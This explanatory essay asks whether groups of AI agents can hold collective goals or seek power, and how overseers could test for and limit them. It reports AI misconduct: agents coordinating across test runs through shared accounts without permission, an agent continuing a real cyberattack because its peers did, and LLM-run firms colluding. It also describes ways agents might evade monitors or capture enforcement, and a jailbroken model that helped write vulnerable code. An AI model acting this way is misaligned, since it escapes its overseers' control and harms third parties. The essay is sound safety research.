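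In the largest groups, the busiest tenth of active agents accounted for about 34% of the activity. Venkatesh and Cui explain this with a simple model in which agents tend to respond to statements that have already attracted responses:

P(i) = x(i)^β / Σ x(j)^β

- P(i) is the probability that the next response goes to statement i.
- x(i) is the number of responses that it has already attracted.
- β is how strongly past attention attracts more. At β = 0, every statement has an equal chance.
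- Σ adds up the same quantity for all the statements.

If one statement has ten responses and another has five, the first has a 67% chance of getting the next response when β is 1 and an 80% chance when β is 2. A small early lead can therefore grow, and such leads grew more in larger groups. The agents that made the early statements become influential whether or not they want influence.

This is accumulation without anyone seeking it, though of attention rather than money or machines. An agent that produces much of the discussion may have no control over what the group does, and may not help the group. As groups grew, they became better at raising new points and disagreements than at combining them, and 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. Venkatesh and Cui didn't compare these groups with single agents.

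Their model also suggests a way to test whether an agent gained influence by luck or by seeking it. If luck is the cause, repeating the same task with a different agent speaking first should change which agents become influential. An agent that kept becoming influential no matter who spoke first would need another explanation.

### Is there a real case of collective agency?

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had a goal of its own. Several incidents since then have looked like possible cases, but the test is still whether ascribing a goal to the group helps predict what it does.

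The closest evidence comes from safety testing. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across separate test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An account can outlast the agent that made it, so the agents' combined access could keep growing even though each agent runs only briefly.

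But we can explain this without a collective goal. Each instance had a test to complete, and a ready-made account would help with it. The evidence for a collective goal would be stronger if instances had set up accounts they had no use for themselves, or had tried to replace deleted accounts after finishing their own tests.

The same source describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification. The agent might have stopped if it had been working alone. The group's possible influence is worrying, but it looks more like conformity than a collective goal. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents in recent incidents of this kind already shared the goal of solving a security task.

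In a third case, from 2025, a hacking group used a team of Claude agents for espionage. People supplied the goal, so the case is not evidence that a group of agents can develop its own.

Experiments have not produced a clear example either. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic gave three identical Claude instances contradictory tasks on the same server. Paliskara and colleagues cite the same research as showing that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a turf war. Sharing the same weights did not give the instances a common purpose.

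There is still no convincing case of a group of AI agents seeking power. Some agents have coordinated without permission, and some have used resources that others left behind, but their own tasks are enough to explain what we know they did.

### How far to trust the simulations

Nearly all these experiments give a group a fixed supply of resources, or a game with no outsiders, so the group has little or no opportunity to take anything from the rest of the world. They can show agents competing, wasting resources or failing to cooperate, but not whether a group would try to expand if it had the chance.

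The wording of a prompt also affects how agents behave. Language models have learned from many stories in which desperate people turn on one another, and a prompt about starvation and attacks may lead a model to continue that kind of story. Researchers could check this by keeping the rules but changing the scenario, so that residents become departments, cash becomes staff hours, and an attack becomes a request to take over another department. If power-seeking drops sharply, the original scenario was causing much of it.

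Willis and colleagues leave out the story but still tell the models which attitude to adopt. Their results show what could happen if many users ask for selfish assistants, but not how many users will. *Worse Together* uses requests that are closer to ordinary use, although they were chosen to conflict.

Labels from other models create a further problem when the behavior is rare. If 20 of the 1,000 acts in a log are power-seeking, a labeling model that finds all 20 but also mislabels 2% of the rest will report about 40, and about half of those will be mistakes. *Human Values Matter* reports a hand check of 30 labeled stretches of the log that found no errors, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Paliskara and colleagues did not check their models' judgments of consent and fabrication against human judgments. Their main results are more reliable, because software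 scored them directly from what the agents did.

### An experiment that could find a collective drive

A better experiment would let agents take resources from outside the group and would count those resources directly. Suppose that ten agents each have a week of data analysis to do, and each job needs two machines. Any agent can claim spare machines from a large outside pool, and taking one doesn't leave less for the others. The prompts don't mention survival, rivals or winning. The researchers count how many machines the agents claim beyond the 20 they need, under three conditions:

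| Condition | What the agents see | Extra machines (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Only their own work | 20 |
| Recorded messages | Messages from an earlier group, which nobody will answer | 28 |
| Connected | Live messages and a shared log | 35 |

The 20 extra machines in the first condition come from the members' own drives added together. Seeing other agents' messages adds eight, perhaps because the agents copy what others did or learn how to claim machines. Live contact adds another seven. A researcher who only compared agents working alone with a connected group would have attributed all 15 of those machines to the group.

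This would be expensive but possible. If the total typically varies by about 10 machines from run to run, 30 runs of each condition would probably be enough to detect a difference of seven machines. One pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* with a team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, the 90 runs would use roughly 4 billion tokens.

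The extra seven machines would still not prove that the group has its own drive, since the agents might simply be helping one another finish. To test this, the researchers could wait until the jobs are done and then remove ten of the extra machines. Agents that wanted machines only for their work would have no reason to replace them. If the group claimed about ten more, the researchers could remove those too and block the usual way of claiming machines. If the group then found another way back to 35, it would be acting as if it had a target.

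They would then need to find out where the target came from. They could replace the agents one at a time with new ones that each claim only two extra machines when working alone. If the group still returned to 35 after all ten originals had been replaced, the originals' drives could not explain it. The target might instead come from the shared log, where an early agent could have written that the team should always keep 55 machines. Deleting that line would show whether the group was pursuing more machines or just following an old instruction.

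## When a collective can usefully be said to have goals

If a group of agents keeps returning to the same number of machines, whether it has a goal depends on what we require of a goal. By one standard, it is enough that ascribing the goal to the group helps us predict what it does. By a stricter standard, the group must have attitudes of its own and be able to act on them.

### Prediction or attitudes

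The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the predictive standard in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He argued that a thing has beliefs and desires only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict its behavior. If we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, then for that purpose it wants to win, whether or not we find a desire inside it.

Dennett argues in *The intentional stance* that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires captures an objective pattern, so goals are not just a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict the human future from physics alone. They would still miss this pattern if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to be home by six might take a bus, call a taxi or walk, depending on the traffic and the weather. The Martians could predict each trip, but they would not see that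 the same desire explains all three.

A bigger worry is that the standard attributes goals to too many things. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees predicts what it does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* responds with a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different things it senses, and no single chemical mechanism accounts for just those behaviors. A single mechanism does account for everything the thermostat does, so the goal adds nothing to the explanation. By this condition, a data center that gives more machines to the busiest pipelines has no goal of concentrating machines, because the scheduling rule already explains the pattern.

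Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter condition. They hold that a group is an agent if it has its own representations of the world, its own motivations, and the capacity to process these and act on them. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarizes their position that good social science often has to ascribe such states to groups, although group agency still has individualistic foundations.

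An engineer can use this standard to decide what to look for in a team of agents. Suppose the team's shared log contains a count of its machines and an instruction to keep 55 of them, and every agent reads the log and acts on it. The count represents the world, the instruction supplies a motivation, and the agents' routine connects the two. If the engineer finds nothing like this, the team may still be predictable, but List and Pettit would have less reason to call it an agent.

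Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: the group pursues a purpose flexibly, its members go along with it, they authorize a voice for the group, they construct that voice, and the group can make commitments. A group of AI agents could have only the first element. It would then pursue a target flexibly but be unable to negotiate with its overseers or keep a promise to them.

### A decision that most members oppose

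A group's attitudes can differ from those of its members even when every member is consistent. Suppose that three agents agree to rent a second machine if, and only if, the remaining work will take more than two hours and the user would approve the cost:

| Agent | More than two hours of work? | Would the user approve? | Rent the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Page agent | Yes | No | No |
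| Testing agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. It resembles the majority cycles that agents can produce when they rank database designs, but here the agents only answer yes-or-no questions. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual answers and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

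The team can avoid the inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. If it votes only on whether to rent the machine, it won't rent one, but it can't defend this by citing the majority's views on the two conditions. If it votes only on the conditions and deduces from them whether to rent, it rents the machine against the wishes of two of its three members.

List and Pettit see this second procedure as a way for a group to have a mind of its own, because the decision follows from the group's recorded views and not from what most members want. A safety tester who asked each agent separately would hear two refusals and might expect the team not to rent anything. But the example doesn't show that the team wants machines for their own sake, because the team's rule for when to rent one might come directly from the user.

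### Testing a group by changing its members' situation

Explaining a group's past behavior is easier than predicting what it will do when someone tries to stop it. The Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter about whether a system "is" an agent* includes the objection that Dennett's approach can't by itself support arguments about AI risk. To predict behavior in new situations, we also need assumptions about the mechanism that produces it.

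Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, keep Dennett's emphasis on prediction but require the predictions to survive interventions. Their test works like this:

1. Model the members, including how each one changes its way of choosing when its circumstances change.
2. Model the group as one agent, with a single decision and a utility function that it maximizes.
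3. Set up a translation between the two models. It has to cover both outcomes and interventions, so that a change to the members corresponds to some change in the single-agent model.
4. Intervene on the members and translate the result.
5. Make the corresponding change in the single-agent model and compare.

The single-agent model is valid if the two results match for every intervention that the translation covers:

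P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

- y is the intervention on the members.
- V is what happens in the model of the members, and τ translates it into the terms of the single-agent model.
- ω(y) is the translated intervention.
- V* is what happens in the single-agent model.
- P gives the probability of each result. If a model has several stable outcomes, the full sets have to match.

The main example is actor-critic, a common type of learning system. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and aims only to be accurate. The actor aims only to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Suppose that going north leads to a harbor 90% of the time and going south leads there 20% of the time. The chance of a reward is 80% at the harbor and 10% anywhere else. An accurate critic rates north at 0.73 and south at 0.24, so the actor goes north. If the two reward chances are swapped,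 an accurate critic rates north at 0.17 and south at 0.66, so the actor goes south.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, whatever the probabilities are, a single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices as the two parts together. The pair is trying to get the reward, although neither part is. An earlier analysis of the two parts had implied that neither had an incentive to influence where the system ended up, which seemed wrong because the system plainly steers toward rewards. Modeling the pair as a single agent resolves this conflict, and it also shows how someone could check every member's goals and miss the goal of the whole.

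The proof relies on the critic always learning the right predictions. It covers changes to the actor's choice, to where actions lead and to the rewards, but not changes to the critic. If someone froze the critic's ratings before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep going north, and the single-agent model would be wrong. An overseer could therefore stop the pair from pursuing rewards by freezing the critic, without retraining the actor.

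### When the test rules out a collective agent

Any group would count as having goals if we could attribute any goal we liked to it. Even a rock maximizes a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome. No behavior could contradict that description, because we can't use it to predict anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of choosing changes in response to some change in its circumstances.

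They then prove that members can't form a non-trivial agent under three conditions:

- The members that make up the group's decision never change their rules for choosing, whatever happens elsewhere.
- The translation keeps apart all the different situations that the group's choice directly depends on.
- Every intervention in the single-agent model corresponds to some possible intervention on the members.

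A member with a fixed rule can act differently at different times, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on only if the room is cold. But if someone rewired the thermostat so that closing the switch cooled the room, it would still close the switch when the room was cold. A pipeline of services that all work this way could be very capable and still lack any non-trivial goal.

The condition about distinguishing situations keeps us from mistaking a change in circumstances for a change in goals. Suppose a service requests a machine whenever the price is below $1, but the single-agent model records only whether a machine is available. If prices fall, the service will request machines more often, and the group will seem to want machines more, even though the service's rule hasn't changed.

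How to apply the theorem to language models is less clear. A model's weights usually don't change while it works, but its plans do. We could describe this as one fixed rule with a huge number of possible inputs, or as a new rule each time the model makes a new plan. The theorem applies only under the first description, and only if the single-agent model keeps track of all those inputs. So frozen weights are not enough to show that a group of language models can't be a collective agent.

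Members that share a goal can also fail the test. Suppose two agents each store their files on server A or server B. Each gets 2 points if both use B, 1 point if both use A, and nothing if they choose different servers. A single agent controlling both choices would use B. But if the two agents are already using A, neither gains by moving alone, so they can get stuck. They would pass if each chose on the assumption that the other would do the same. Whether copies with the same goal act as one agent may therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

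### Countries as agents

Voting can have the opposite effect and turn people who disagree into something like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. People gain from some pollution at home, gain less as it grows, and suffer from the world total.

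The researchers then reduced some citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by giving each country one utility function of the same form. To do this, they trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to predict how a change in the citizens would change the countries' goals, and tested it on another 500.

They compared three voting rules. To see how these differ, ignore the other countries and suppose that three citizens want pollution levels of 2, 5 and 9, and care equally strongly:

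- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting.** Citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, which is about 5.3. Payments make it best for each citizen to be honest.
- **Median voting.** The country chooses the middle level, 5.
- **Random dictatorship.** The country picks one citizen at random, who decides for everyone. The level is 2, 5 or 9.

The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur if nobody had intervened. These were the average errors, added up over the five countries:

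| Rule | Baseline error | Error when treating countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The VCG result was almost guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the same form as the country's utility function, so the only remaining errors come from the neural network. The median result is more informative, because nothing in the set-up ensured a good fit. However, the fit may be partly because the citizens' preferences came from fairly narrow ranges, so the median citizen was probably close to the average.

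The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores the interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't compare their model with a network that predicted pollution without giving countries any goals. Their results therefore show that goals were enough to predict what countries did under two of the rules, but not that goals were necessary.

Under random dictatorship, a country follows one person's coherent preferences at any given time, but the person keeps changing. If we predict the country's behavior by assuming it has goals, some of our error will be due to chance, which would also make a model without goals less accurate. A team of AI agents could be similar if whichever agent writes to the log first decides what happens next. The team might look purposeful for an hour but have no lasting goal that extra resources would serve.

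A group can also be predictable and hard to influence through its members. If the citizen who wanted 9 decides that 6 is enough, VCG voting lowers the level from about 5.3 to 4.3, but median voting leaves it at 5. Similarly, retraining one member of a team may not change what the team does if that member's vote wasn't decisive.

### A diagnostic for power-seeking

We could use the same approach to test whether a collective is seeking resources. Suppose ten agents hold 50 machines in total, and an overseer takes 20. There are three simple possibilities. A goal-directed group tries to get the machines back. A selected group grew because agents that gained machines multiplied, so the group regrows as those agents multiply again. In a mere aggregate, each agent uses whatever machines it has, and the group's total is only the sum of what the agents hold.

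| What the overseer does | Mere aggregate | Selected group | Goal-directed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 20 machines | Stays at 30 | Returns to 50 after 11 periods | Returns to 50 as soon as it can claim more |
| Also blocks the usual way of claiming machines | Stays at 30 | Returns to 50 after 63 periods | Looks for another way |

The selected group in this example grows by 5% per period. Only one agent was using another method before the block, and afterward its share has to grow from 1 machine to 21.

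This proposed diagnostic is not an established test, and it could go wrong in several ways. The most serious is that each agent might have its own goal. If every agent wants five machines, the total will return to 50 without any collective goal. To check for this, the overseer could wait until all the jobs are finished, then take all 20 machines from the same four agents and stop those four from claiming more. The other six would still have the five machines each that they wanted, and they wouldn't need more for work. If they claim another 20 anyway, they are defending the group's total.

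Ordinary software can also pass the test. Cloud companies offer programs that replace a failed machine within minutes, which can be explained without ascribing a goal to the whole system. The unity condition suggests blocking several different routes to the outcome in turn. A program that can only restart machines will stop at the first obstacle it has no rule for, whereas a goal-directed group would keep finding new routes to the same outcome, even if those routes had nothing else in common.

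How quickly a collective adapts is poor evidence of whether it plans. Eleven periods of selection take 11 minutes if the operator copies the most successful agents every minute, while a group that plans may have to wait weeks for someone to sign a contract. Whether any agent was already using the new route is better evidence, although selection can also favor members that plan.

A group that doesn't recover might still want the machines. It could be too disorganized to replace them, like the teams of coders who each left safety to someone else. It might decide that replacements aren't worth the effort or resources, or wait until nobody is watching. Overseers would also have to run the test where a collective could fail it safely, and capable agents may notice that the setting is artificial. The test is therefore better at detecting collective goals than at ruling them out.

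### Overseeing the group or its members

Treating a collective as having goals is most useful when its members compensate for one another. If six agents replace whatever machines the other four lose, an overseer who corrects agents one at a time will keep being surprised. Assuming that the group has the goal of keeping 50 machines lets the overseer predict the replacements and target the log or voting rule that members use to coordinate.

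In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give another reason to take this approach. They suggest that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. Such agents could form group agents, much as people form corporations. Corporate law already makes a firm liable as a single entity, and Tomašev and colleagues think something similar could work when no single agent is fully responsible for a harm.

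One proposal is to watch for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These are signs of ability and coordination, not of a goal. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would probably have shown the same signs. Holding a group liable works only if the group has money to lose or an owner who has to pay.

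The best argument for overseeing only the members is that members are what people can change. A developer can train an agent, inspect it, replace it or remove its access. Any goal of the group has to work through its members, which fits List's point about individualistic foundations. In the known incidents with groups of AI agents, the members' own tasks were enough to explain what happened. Hammond and colleagues warn that methods for finding a single agent's goals, such as studying its internal workings, might not easily carry over to goals that exist only at the level of the group.

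But a collective can be unsafe even if each of its members is safe. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that used AI models to write vulnerable code. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but cautious, succeeded 43% of the time when combined with a version of Llama 2 70B whose safeguards had been bypassed. The researchers split up the task themselves, so the pair had no goal of its own. Checking each model separately would still have missed what the two could do together.

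### Regulating rules and resources

Overseers could also set limits without deciding whether a collective has goals. A limit of 60 machines stops a goal-directed group, a group shaped by selection and a collection of greedy individuals at the same point, as long as they can't get around it.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) develops this idea into a "governance graph", a public set of rules that specifies an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. Software monitors what agents do and applies the penalties, without needing any information about their goals or internal workings. A penalty S reduces an agent's payoff from breaking a rule from u to u − S. When S is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule alone, each agent's best choice is to comply as long as the others do.

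The calculation assumes the software catches every violation. If an agent gains $300 by breaking a rule and gets caught one time in four, the penalty has to be more than $1,200 to deter it. The argument also covers only agents that act alone. Suppose one agent would gain $300 by breaking the rule alone, but four could gain $500 each by breaking it together. A $400 fine that is always imposed would deter the lone agent but not the four.

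This weakens one of the main advantages that Pierucci and colleagues claim. They point out that checking agents for harmful interactions requires considering every pair, and 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs. They argue that the rules need checking only once, and that monitoring work then grows in proportion to the number of agents. But whether a penalty is large enough depends on what the agents can gain together, which may change as new agents join.

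Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, tested the approach on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to produce of two goods. They could collude by specializing, so that each firm dominated the market for one good. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching pairs and in mixed ones, and ran each condition 90 times:

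| Condition | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban on collusion in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring, warnings and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100%. The software issued 427 fines, so the firms kept breaking the rules, but severe collusion became rare without anyone having to decide whether the two firms had become one agent.

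The software penalized firms for dominating a market and for specializing, and the collusion score is based on the same two things. The firms may therefore have learned to lower their scores while finding other ways to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds. They tested only two firms at a time, so they don't know how well the method would work with more firms or with firms that can talk to each other.

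Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of protection, because each layer will sometimes fail. Some of them act directly on the flow of resources:

- An automatic brake slows or halts activity when one group of agents rapidly takes over a resource.
- Taxes discourage agents from accumulating dangerous amounts of computing power.
- Every agent has a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and so do any agents it creates. Without this, an agent limited to ten machines could create five more agents and claim 60.
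- Some of the thresholds that trigger an investigation stay secret, so that agents can't stop just short of them.

A more basic measure is to control what enters and leaves a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by some of the same researchers, classifies markets of AI agents partly by how permeable their boundaries are. Agents in a sealed market can trade only with one another, so they can't take anything from the rest of the world, but much of a market's value comes from its effects outside. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favor a boundary with a limited number of monitored openings. They admit that human monitors might not be able to keep up, and that a capable group of agents could manipulate them.

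A regulator who limits a collective's resources still has to decide which agents belong to it. If 100 agents with different owners each hold ten machines, each may be within its individual limit while the group holds 1,000. Shared ownership is easy to check, but agents that coordinate through a public log may have nothing else in common. The six agents that replaced what the other four had lost would be good candidates for a single limit, whoever owned them.

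Whether a collective has goals matters most when it can influence the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork of AI agents, could capture the system that enforces the rules. A collective without goals would have no reason to try this, though selection might still favor agents that happen to benefit from weak enforcement. Repeated audits could catch that drift. A collective with goals could treat the regulator as an obstacle and look for a way around it, so its members should have no access to the enforcement software.
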